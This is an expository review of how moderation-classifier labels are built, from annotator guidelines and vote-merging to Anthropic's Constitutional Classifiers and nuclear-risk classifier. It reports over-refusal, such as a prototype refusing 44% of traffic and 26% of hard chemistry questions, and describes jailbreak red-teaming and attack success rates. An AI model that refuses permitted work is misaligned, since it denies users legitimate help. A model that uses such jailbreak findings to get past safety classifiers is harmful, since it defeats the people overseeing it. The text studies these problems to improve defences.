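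Defining a concept by a list makes it easier to label, but anything not on the list no longer counts as sensitive. Under this list, a call to join a banned protest and a graphic description of a car crash are not sensitive, but swearing is, whoever or whatever it refers to. The sample post in the *X-Sensitive* dataset card calls the idea of aliens "so fucking cool" and is labelled "profanity". In the two-way version, which only separates sensitive posts from the rest, that post gets the same label as one encouraging suicide. A "sensitive content" classifier trained on these labels is largely a detector of swearing, because profanity applies to 30.4% of all the tweets, or about 62% of the sensitive ones, while drugs apply to 3.9% and self-harm to 3.0%.

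A single sentence in a guideline can also affect how an example is labelled. Under the definition of the drugs category, the newspaper report on a dealer's trial was a doubtful case because it mentions sales. The annotators' instructions also exclude posts "merely talking about drugs", which probably makes the report a negative example.

Platform policies have more structure than a list of categories. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke public policies on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury into 93 elementary rules and 92 relations between them. One rule may override another, as when a platform bans depictions of sexual violence but allows them in posts that condemn it. A rule may also apply only if another holds. Experts marked some of the paper's image-and-text cases as undecidable without information about the audience or purpose. X-Sensitive's annotators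 could also ask for more context, but the dataset's final labels include no "it depends" option, so a classifier trained on them learns a yes or a no for those posts too.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely record which guideline they based a label on, and proposes storing it with each example. A platform that changed its rule on codeine leaflets could then find the labels to revise without rereading every example. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) make a related criticism in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, that the labels in X-Sensitive and similar datasets merge offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions into one judgement.

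### Asking for opinions or enforcing a rule

Annotators can judge whether they personally find a post hateful or whether it meets someone else's definition of hateful. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach *descriptive* and the second *prescriptive*. Descriptive labelling works like an opinion survey, where disagreement is welcome. Prescriptive labelling requires annotators to set aside their own views and apply one guideline, so a disagreement means either that somebody misapplied it or that it is unclear.

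Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group made the same judgement with only a short definition.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
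|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. Agreement was 73.9%, but kappa was only 0.20 because annotators called most of the posts harmless, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

Members of the control group, who received only a short definition, agreed with each other no more than those asked for their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. So if annotators had only a paragraph to work from, a dataset may look prescriptive but still record their personal views. Röttger and colleagues tested only one set of guidelines, on 200 posts. The high kappa shows that people applied those guidelines consistently, but they could also have applied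 bad guidelines consistently.

X-Sensitive falls between the two approaches. The researchers recruited 523 coders online, all selected for fluent English, and gave them a page of definitions and 15 worked examples. They used hidden test questions to remove careless coders, but this may also have removed some who understood a question and disagreed with the researchers' answer. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (related to kappa, with 1 again meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance), was 0.56 for sensitive against not sensitive and 0.49 across all the categories.

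Annotators often disagree about labels. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of 0.50 for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, with averages between 0.36 and 0.65 depending on the language. For scams, a rare category, annotators gave the same answer more than 97% of the time, but chance agreement was so high that the average kappa across languages was only 0.25. Part of the disagreement comes from annotators who are individually inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a research survey, cites a finding that annotators give inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though this finding is not specific to moderation.

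Training annotators can reduce disagreement, and it can also change the guideline. *ALTO* (2026) is a corpus of online gender-based abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili. Its researchers met the annotators after each of the first two batches and found that the definition of "gendered" content did not settle how to label posts that insult a man with a slur for women. They decided that such posts are gendered but in most cases are not gender-based violence, and had earlier posts relabelled to match. Without the meetings, the dataset would have used the same label with two different definitions. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 24 datasets were built with meetings of this kind, and only 10 explicitly mentioned revising the guideline afterwards. About half reported no clear quality checks.

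### Merging the answers

Most training procedures need one label per post, so someone has to choose a rule for combining annotators' answers. Wang and colleagues found that 48 datasets used a simple majority, 27 brought in additional annotators, 8 settled disputes in meetings and 9 discarded disputed posts. Discarding those posts removes the cases from which a classifier could learn where the boundary lies.

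The merging rule acts as a threshold of its own. Suppose that a certain share of all possible annotators would call a post sensitive, and that three of them, picked at random, answer yes or no. The chance that the post becomes a positive example is then:

| Share who would answer yes | One yes is enough | Majority | All three must answer yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
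| 80% | 99% | 90% | 51% |

A post that 30% of people find sensitive is usually labelled positive under the most lenient rule and almost never under the strictest. Even under majority vote, about one in five such posts is labelled positive because of which annotators happened to see it.

Antypas and colleagues let coders answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and applied a category if at least one coder answered yes and nobody answered no. They describe this as a way to favour recall, and it does turn one yes and two "not sure" answers into a positive. But it turns two yes answers and one no into a negative, where a majority vote would give a positive. When nobody is unsure, the rule is the strictest in the table. Antypas and colleagues released the individual answers, so others can recompute the labels with a different rule.

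The coders originally labelled hate speech, meaning attacks on characteristics such as race or religion, separately from other attacks. Their agreement was so low that the researchers merged the two categories into "conflictual language". A classifier trained on the merged labels has no examples that distinguish an attack on someone's religion from an insult to a referee.

When violations are rare, the way annotators resolve disagreements can determine the main results. When Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts, their two annotators initially disagreed on 31. They resolved 21 through discussion, refining the guidelines in the process, and a third annotator decided the other 10. There were more disputed posts than violations in the final labels, so a slightly stricter or looser reading could have changed the measured recall considerably. Among posts that Bluesky had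 already labelled, the two annotators disagreed on 163, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats.

### What classifiers learned from X-Sensitive

The best classifier that Antypas and colleagues trained on X-Sensitive was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, with 8 billion weights. Its F1, averaged over the sensitive and non-sensitive classes, was 0.86. The scores for single categories varied much more:

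| Category | Share of tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 30.4% | 0.91 |
| Sexually explicit | 9.7% | 0.86 |
| Conflictual language | 17.3% | 0.62 |
| Spam | 3.4% | 0.61 |
| Drugs | 3.9% | 0.54 |
| Self-harm | 3.0% | 0.51 |

Scarcity explains some of this. The 5,000 training tweets included roughly 200 about drugs and 150 about self-harm. But scarcity does not explain why conflictual language is much harder to detect than sexual material, despite being more common. The researchers suggest that its features are subtler. The coders' trouble with that category may also have contributed, because inconsistent labels interfere with training and lower the test score.

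Existing moderation tools did worse on the two-way test. OpenAI's service scored 0.72 and Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, scored 0.70. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. OpenAI's service has no category for profanity, so the post about aliens falls outside what it is designed to flag, but the test counts a failure to flag it as a miss. GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, scored 0.76 when its prompt only named the categories and 0.83 when the prompt also included a few labelled examples. The examples probably gave it some information about how X-Sensitive's makers understood those names.

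### Does the label measure the concept it names?

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They call the abstract concept a *construct* and the procedure that turns it into data an *operationalisation*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the procedure captures the concept. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computer science, where system builders often treat the concept and its measurement as the same thing.

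One example is software that American health systems use to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care. It predicted the future cost of care instead of need. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses, so their costs were lower. In one system, they made up only 18% of the patients the software selected. The software could predict costs accurately and still miss patients who needed extra care.

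Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity from *reliability*, which means that repeated measurements give similar results. They divide validity into seven aspects, each of which suggests a question about a "sensitive content" label:

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the labels look plausible? |
| Content validity | Do they cover the whole concept and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with other, well-tested measures of it? |
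| Discriminant validity | Do they also track something else, such as dialect or topic? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that played no part in labelling, such as users' complaints? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what researchers already have reason to believe about such content? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when someone acts on them? |

Content validity is hard to establish when people dispute the concept. Jacobs and Wallach recommend that builders state which understanding of it they are measuring, so that others can debate the values involved as well as the mathematics. By that standard, X-Sensitive is a fairly good measure of what platforms' guidelines restrict but a poor measure of what is harmful to read.

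### CensorshipDetector and labels that come from a corpus

Some builders don't use annotators and instead label each text according to its source. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) did this in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* to build CensorshipDetector, a classifier for Chinese text. They wanted to find out whether chatbots' answers resemble text that has been through state censorship.

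They labelled the text of Chinese Wikipedia "uncensored" and 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, a mainland Chinese online encyclopedia, "censored". They had good reasons to regard Baike as a censored source. Its contributors must register under their real names, reviewers check edits before publication, and some sensitive pages require citations from state media. But the label describes the conditions under which an article was published, not whether censorship changed its text, so a Baike article about a fern is labelled "censored" just as one about a political leader is.

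CensorshipDetector was 99.98% accurate on encyclopedia articles held back from training. This is suspiciously high, because many encyclopedia articles cover subjects that censors have little reason to touch. The classifier must have learned differences between the two websites that also appear in those articles, such as layout or stock phrases.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested the classifier on news, where it labelled 91% of the articles correctly. It classified 93% of 3,007 Chinese state media articles as censored, and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* as uncensored. They conclude that it is a reasonable indicator of whether text has been subject to censorship, and does more than measure cultural differences between the two encyclopedias. The news test shows that the classifier doesn't rely only on quirks of the two websites. However, like the original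 data, the test confounds censorship with source, because all the censored articles come from mainland institutions and all the uncensored ones from an American newspaper. The two groups also differ in vocabulary, choice of subject and attitude to the Chinese government. Jacobs and Wallach warn about this kind of check, in which two measures agree because they share a weakness.

The results on chatbots are also mixed. Ahmed and colleagues asked seven models about censored subjects and, as a control, about random neutral nouns, using both the Simplified characters of mainland China and the Traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. They converted all the answers to Simplified characters before analysis. When they asked in Chinese about censored subjects, four models gave significantly more "censored" answers in Simplified. But two models also showed a significant difference for the neutral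 nouns, as did four when the question was in English and only the answer in Chinese, and censorship is unlikely to explain those differences. The two Claude models gave almost no censored answers to Chinese questions in Simplified but a substantial portion in Traditional, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of training text in each script could explain part of what they found.

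The 91% is therefore best read as the classifier's accuracy at telling mainland official writing from writing published outside mainland controls. For some comparisons, that distinction may be an adequate proxy for censorship. A harder test would use posts that mainland writers published and censors later deleted, since these combine mainland language with content the state rejected.

### Why annotators disagree

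*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement among annotators to three sources that need different remedies. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging a user's question instead of the chatbot's reply, and then they need better training. The policy may be ambiguous, as when it bans "offensive language" but leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it, and then someone has to rewrite it. Or annotators may hold different values, which neither training nor rewriting will change. The last two sources can be hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

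The answers alone don't show why annotators disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed their disagreements. They separated out errors, cases in which both answers were right, and cases that followed from an earlier disagreement, which left the disagreements they couldn't explain.

Oesterling and colleagues tried to recover each annotator's implicit policy from labels alone. Their software detects which of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", occur in a text, then fits a simple formula that predicts one annotator's labels from those concepts. Comparing the formulas shows where two annotators weigh the same content differently. The formulas matched the labels of language models acting as annotators more than 80% of the time. By design, a concept can only push a formula's prediction towards "unsafe", so the formulas can't fully express the rule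 of an annotator who accepts drug slang in a news report but not in an advertisement.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts they were split purely between "hateful" and "offensive", so they agreed that the post was bad and differed over how bad. (In the other 57.4%, at least one worker considered the post normal.)

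HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that had led to their decision, so their disagreements can be checked for carelessness. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had evidently noticed the same things in the post and applied different standards to them, although carelessness could still explain a few of the disagreements.

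### Who the annotators are

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's identities and beliefs predict their labels. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people, and then answer questions about their attitudes. The more strongly annotators endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they rated those five posts (a correlation of −0.57). Annotators who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm gave higher racism ratings (0.53), and more conservative annotators gave lower ones (−0.44). Black annotators rated the posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did, but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

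Annotators' beliefs predicted their labels better than race did, so a builder who recruits a racially balanced group may still end up with an unbalanced set of views. In a second study, which resembled ordinary dataset construction, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. The main associations were in the same direction as in the first study, but fewer were statistically significant. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, and found that on anti-Black posts the scores more closely matched the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs. Annotators' beliefs also affected their ratings of African American English, a dialect that classifiers often misjudge.

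In later work, the direction of such effects depended on which group a post targeted. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from annotators who belonged to the targeted group with ratings from annotators who did not. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Replacing outsiders with insiders would therefore make a classifier stricter on posts about Asian people and more lenient on posts about the other groups.

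Members of a group also differ in their opinions, so one member can't speak for the whole group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies slurs reclaimed by the communities they target, and argues that simple comparisons of insiders and outsiders miss the range of views within each community. *Beyond Consensus* adds that the effect of identity depends on the task, and that a group average doesn't consistently predict what an individual will do.

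In the X-Sensitive dataset, non-binary coders applied the conflictual label to 20% of tweets, while men and women applied it to 14%. Only 12 coders were non-binary, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

### One rule or many judgements

A platform has practical reasons to enforce one rule. It must either leave a post up or take it down, and users can reasonably expect it to treat identical posts alike. Röttger and colleagues point out that a written guideline also lets outsiders read the standard and object to it. If labels instead come from a majority vote among annotators following their own views, the standard is unwritten and changes when the annotators change. Prescriptive labelling also lets builders respond to a disagreement by correcting the annotator or revising the guideline.

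Those advantages depend on who writes the rule. A company can enforce a guideline consistently and still ignore the people the abuse targets. No guideline covers every case either, so annotators still rely on personal judgement for the rest, and this is harder to notice because the dataset is presented as free of it.

A majority vote discards information about how much annotators disagreed. Training then treats a post that split annotators two to one the same as a post on which everyone agreed. One way to preserve the disagreement is to use a *soft label*, which records the share of votes for each category, so that two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" become 0.67 and 0.33. Another is to train a separate output for each annotator.

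Muhumuza and colleagues compared both remedies with ordinary majority labels on HateXplain. The version with separate outputs covered 106 annotators and averaged their predictions:

| Training labels | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
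| One output per annotator | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can recover what the majority vote lost, and that builders should change the labelling instead, for instance by using a scale of harm from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures don't quite support that, because a prediction counts as correct when it matches the majority label, even on posts where the majority's authority is in question. Soft labels are meant to reproduce the split among annotators, so a fairer test would compare the predicted shares with the actual ones. The confidence figures are stronger evidence. Of the classifiers tested, the one trained on majority labels had the highest confidence when it was wrong about a disputed post, so a system that used it to send uncertain cases to human reviewers would be least likely to send those. Averaging the separate outputs also merges the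 annotators' views again, as they acknowledge.

*Jury learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) avoids that last step. It predicts how individual annotators would judge a new post and lets the system's operator decide how much weight each group should have. A forum for young LGBTQ+ people could give their judgements most of the weight, and another site could use the same training data with different weights. Someone still chooses whose judgement counts, but the choice is now a visible setting that people can change without relabelling the data.

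A classifier trained on labels that preserve disagreement may correctly predict that 30% of people would find a post hateful, but the platform still has to decide whether 30% is enough to remove it. A platform with a settled policy and trained annotators probably gains more from enforcing that policy and keeping each annotator's answers as a check on it. Preserving the whole range of views makes more sense for a dataset that many organisations will use under different rules.

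Jury learning also requires information about who the annotators were. Muhumuza and colleagues could not try it on HateXplain, which lacks that information, and Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets did not report annotators' demographics.

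## What happens when a model writes the examples from a policy?

A classifier's builder can give a language model a written policy and ask it to write texts for each category. Each text therefore has a label before it is written, whereas annotators usually label finished posts. This method suits categories for which real examples are scarce, private or dangerous to collect, such as requests for help with chemical weapons.

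### From a list of categories to a training set

Anthropic used this method to build the classifiers that guard its chatbot, Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them, one that checks the user's message and one that checks Claude's reply. Either can block the exchange. They are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its safety training should prevent.

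The builders first write a *constitution*, a list of harmful and harmless categories in ordinary language. The harmful part of the chemical weapons constitution covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any chemical that the international chemical weapons treaty controls most tightly. It also covers ways around export controls and suppliers' checks. The harmless part lists topics such as common medications and school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but those for mustard gas are not.

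A language model then writes queries for every category, and both harmful and harmless answers to each query. The builders use a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to help users but not to avoid harm, because an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of the harmful examples. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another model finds and removes the refusals. A refusal left among the harmful answers would teach the classifier to flag refusals.

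Next, software creates variants of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the background instructions given to the chatbot, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The variants are meant to keep the original meaning, and therefore the original label, so the classifier learns that language and phrasing don't affect the category. If a paraphrase turns a harmful question into a harmless one, the label becomes wrong.

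The builders also add a pool of harmless queries to reduce false positives. Sharma and colleagues state that they collected these queries from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations with Claude. Finally, the builders fine-tune a language model on the whole collection. The classifier for replies learns to give a score after every *token* (a word or part of a word), so it can stop a reply partway through.

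### What the harmless categories do

The harmless part of the chemical weapons constitution is much longer than the harmful part. It covers harmless chemistry, such as cleaning products, fireworks and soap, and harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as making a sandwich. It also covers plainly harmful subjects unrelated to chemical weapons, including building a bomb, hacking into a hospital and planning an assassination.

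In this training set, a request for help with an assassination is a negative example. "Harmless" means only that the request falls outside this classifier's task. Without such negatives, a classifier could fit its labels by flagging every kind of dangerous request, much as the drugs classifier flagged instructions on every subject until the platform added a recipe.

Some of the harmless categories also reuse the vocabulary of the harmful ones. The harmful list includes purifying chemicals, scaling up production and developing release systems for a weapon. The harmless list includes purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. These harmless categories are near-miss negatives, and they make phrases such as "scaling up" less useful for predicting the label.

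Sharma and colleagues tested how much the harmless categories contribute by retraining the classifiers without the examples generated from them, while keeping the contractors' harmless queries. Including the generated examples raised the classifiers' robustness (their ability to catch jailbreaks within a fixed limit on false positives) by over 40%. When they removed one kind of harmless content at a time, performance fell in each case, especially for the classifier that reads replies.

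Harmless examples probably help a classifier catch harmful requests by allowing a lower threshold, according to the researchers. Suppose the builders accept false alarms on 0.5% of harmless conversations, and 1% of harmless conversations are about household chemicals. A classifier trained without harmless chemistry examples might score all of those conversations at 0.8. The threshold then has to be above 0.8, so a disguised request about a nerve agent that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the household conversations' scores to 0.1, the builders can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the request.

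Negative examples can also be too similar to the positive ones. For an earlier version, a model generated jailbreak attempts and benign counterparts. The researchers left both out of the later version because the supposedly benign texts resembled the harmful categories so closely that they added noise to the labels.

### What the classifiers blocked, and what they refused by mistake

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single method. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

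The researchers then expanded the harmless categories, added training data and reset the thresholds. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the new classifiers. In a public demonstration in February 2025, however, one team found a method that worked on all eight questions.

How often the new classifiers refused harmless requests depended heavily on the subject:

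| Test material | Refusals caused by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random conversations on Claude's website | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from an academic exam for language models (MMLU) | 1.5% |
| Real users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Very difficult chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26% |

The 0.38% increase, measured on 5,000 sampled conversations, amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. The 26% refusal rate on graduate-level chemistry questions is harder to dismiss. Most people never ask a chatbot such questions, so refusing a quarter of them barely changes a classifier's overall refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the classifier's limited ability in chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. The choice of harmless chemistry topics may also have contributed, since most are everyday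 or introductory.

### A probe that learns from another classifier's scores

The successor to this system uses a probe to pick out suspicious exchanges for a stronger classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using the same kind of synthetic exchanges as before. They replaced the yes-or-no labels with scores between 0 and 1 from a larger classifier, itself fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, and trained the probe to reproduce those scores.

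The soft labels here record one model's confidence, though soft labels can also record how human annotators split their votes. The logistic loss works with them unchanged. If the label tᵢ is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the probe's probability is also 0.7. Suppose a question about pesticides is harmless under the constitution and has an original label of 0, but the larger classifier gives it 0.9. The probe then learns to treat the question as harmful. The larger classifier can also correct mistakes, for instance by giving a low score to a supposedly harmful answer that is too vague to help anyone.

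The probe learns the category from examples that one model wrote and another scored.

Another difficulty is that each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about laboratory glassware, and only one of them goes on to discuss a weapon. With labels of 1 and 0, ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, which is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and weight each position t in the loss by

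wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all the scored positions s in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores. A position with a score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The label of a harmful exchange therefore applies mainly to the passages that the probe already scores highest. Nobody marked which passage made the exchange harmful, so the probe's own scores determine where most of the training signal goes.

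Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe trained on the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well as one trained on the extra model's labels. Their main test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information, so it mostly shows that the two probes catch attacks about equally well. The probes could still flag different harmless questions.

A comparison between the probe and a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, gives some reason to expect this. With both set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, the probe blocked nearly as many attacks as the separate classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also ranked the attacks differently, which is one reason the deployed system combines their scores. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score for those exchanges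 gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the separate classifier a weight of 0.45.

### How real conversations set the threshold

A classifier learns from synthetic examples which texts should score higher than others. But the builders choose how many examples of each category to generate, so the mix can't be used to estimate how often real users ask dangerous questions. Anthropic therefore set its thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

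In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits. The system could refuse at most 0.5% more of WildChat's longer conversations than Claude already refused, and at most 5% of its single questions. A third limit applied to test prompts that look harmful but are not. Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule for most of their classifiers, choosing the threshold that flags 0.1% of WildChat.

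A rule of this kind fixes the number of refusals but doesn't determine which requests should be refused. If the builders add a harmful category to the constitution, retrain the classifier, and apply the same rule, the classifier still flags one WildChat conversation in a thousand. Any flags for the new category therefore leave fewer for the old ones.

WildChat's users also differ from Claude's. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Claude's real traffic. The final system, which includes the probe, refused 0.050% during a month-long trial. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%, but that system used a different constitution and was tested on different traffic. Compared with Anthropic's more recent version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073%, the final system's refusal rate was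 about a third lower.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

Anthropic faced a harder version of the same problem with nuclear weapons, because the people who knew what a dangerous question looks like could not share everything they knew. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear weapons stockpile. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that Anthropic was allowed to see it, and Anthropic's staff turned it into a classifier.

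To test the classifier, Anthropic started from example prompts supplied by the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company generated more than 300 prompts, and did so to protect its users' privacy. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic refined it, and the two repeated the cycle.

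Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. In its own account, Anthropic describes the prompts only as tests and does not explain how its staff turned the indicators into a classifier. It is therefore uncertain whether the classifier learned from synthetic examples, although repeated testing with them did shape it.

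In the published test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. If the 3.8% that were wrong were all missed weapons prompts, and the classifier missed 5.2% of those prompts, then weapons prompts made up 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73%, of the test. That leaves about 81 benign prompts out of 300. Zero false alarms on 81 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even a 1% rate would matter in use, because false alarms could far outnumber real weapons requests if those are rare.

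Anthropic deployed the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, where it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic found that a later stage, in which a model summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The company concludes that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data. The indicators were supposed to exclude policy discussions, so the written definition probably excluded these conversations, but the training examples apparently did not include enough like them.

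The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is a useful check on the deployment, but the prompts were deliberately concerning, like those in the original test, so they don't show how many subtler requests the classifier misses.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, and calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". Even if Claude has no such secrets to reveal, a classifier could still help Anthropic notice users who are trying to build a weapon.

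### Revising the category

The strongest practical argument for generating examples is that a builder can change the category without having to collect and annotate new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a revision. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost every biology question, including questions about symptoms or lab results, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5.

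Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm, but does not report how often the classifier misses them.

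The classifier also has a deliberate safety margin, so it covers more than dangerous content and still flags some requests that Anthropic considers very likely benign. A user whose harmless question is diverted can't tell whether it fell within that margin or the classifier made a mistake.

Another advantage is that people can read the constitution. Sharma and colleagues published theirs for chemical weapons, and an outsider can see that bombs are outside its scope. They write that the categories make the classifier's *intended* behaviour interpretable, but its actual behaviour depends on the examples the model generated for each category. One of the harmless categories is "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", and the constitution does not specify how vague an answer has to be. The generated examples determine this case by case, so an auditor would have to read them to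 find out.

A model's existing notion of harm affects such decisions. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on identical data, starting from three versions of the same language model. The classifier that started from the plain pretrained model did best, ahead of one that started from a version with ordinary safety training. They suggest that safety training may have taught the model to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with a constitution that covers only chemical weapons. That experiment concerned the model that learns from the examples, but a similar bias in the model that writes them could be harder to notice, because it would appear in both the training data and any test data from the same source.

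### Synthetic text and human writing

Generated examples can also differ from what people write. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used versions of the language models Llama 3 and Qwen to turn neutral sentences into toxic ones, then trained other models on the results to rewrite toxic text politely. These models did up to 30% worse than models trained on text from people. The researchers traced the gap to the generators' repeated use of a small set of insults. Rewriting is a different task from classification, but the same sentences would also give a classifier few examples of the insults people use.

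Classifiers can perform very differently on text written by models and text written by people. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation service on hate speech from several sources. Its F1 was 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 0.52 on text by people. Human authorship can't explain the whole difference, since F1 also fell to 0.66 on text from GPT-4 and 0.61 on text from OPT, an older Meta model. A high score on one model's writing is therefore poor evidence of how well a classifier will perform on text from other models or from people.

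Generators also differ in what they will write. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes work on synthetic cyberbullying in which some models produced exaggerated or stereotyped abuse and others refused to produce any. A training set from the first kind of model lacks mild cases, and one from the second may have no positive examples.

Builders can reduce these problems by using several models to write the examples. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a system in which multiple language models write hate speech in the voices of many invented people. Using several models made the output more varied and less dependent on any one model's style or safety training. Varied output can still be unrealistic. If none of the models has learned a new slang term for a drug, adding more invented people won't produce it.

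### When models label real posts

A builder who wants real language can collect real posts and have a model write only the labels. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026) studied "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, on the Japanese version of X. A large language model labelled the training posts, people independently labelled a sample to check its work, and a smaller classifier learned from the model's labels. The paper cites evidence that classifiers trained this way can perform almost as well as those trained on human labels. Without the checked sample, nobody would know whether the model's labels matched people's judgments of what counts as ragebait.

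Model labels cost much less than human ones, and *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) cites studies in which they were better than crowd workers' labels. It also reports that their quality depends on how subjective the task is, and that some models tend to choose whichever label comes first in the prompt. Listing "hateful, offensive or normal" in a different order could therefore produce a different training set from the same posts and policy.

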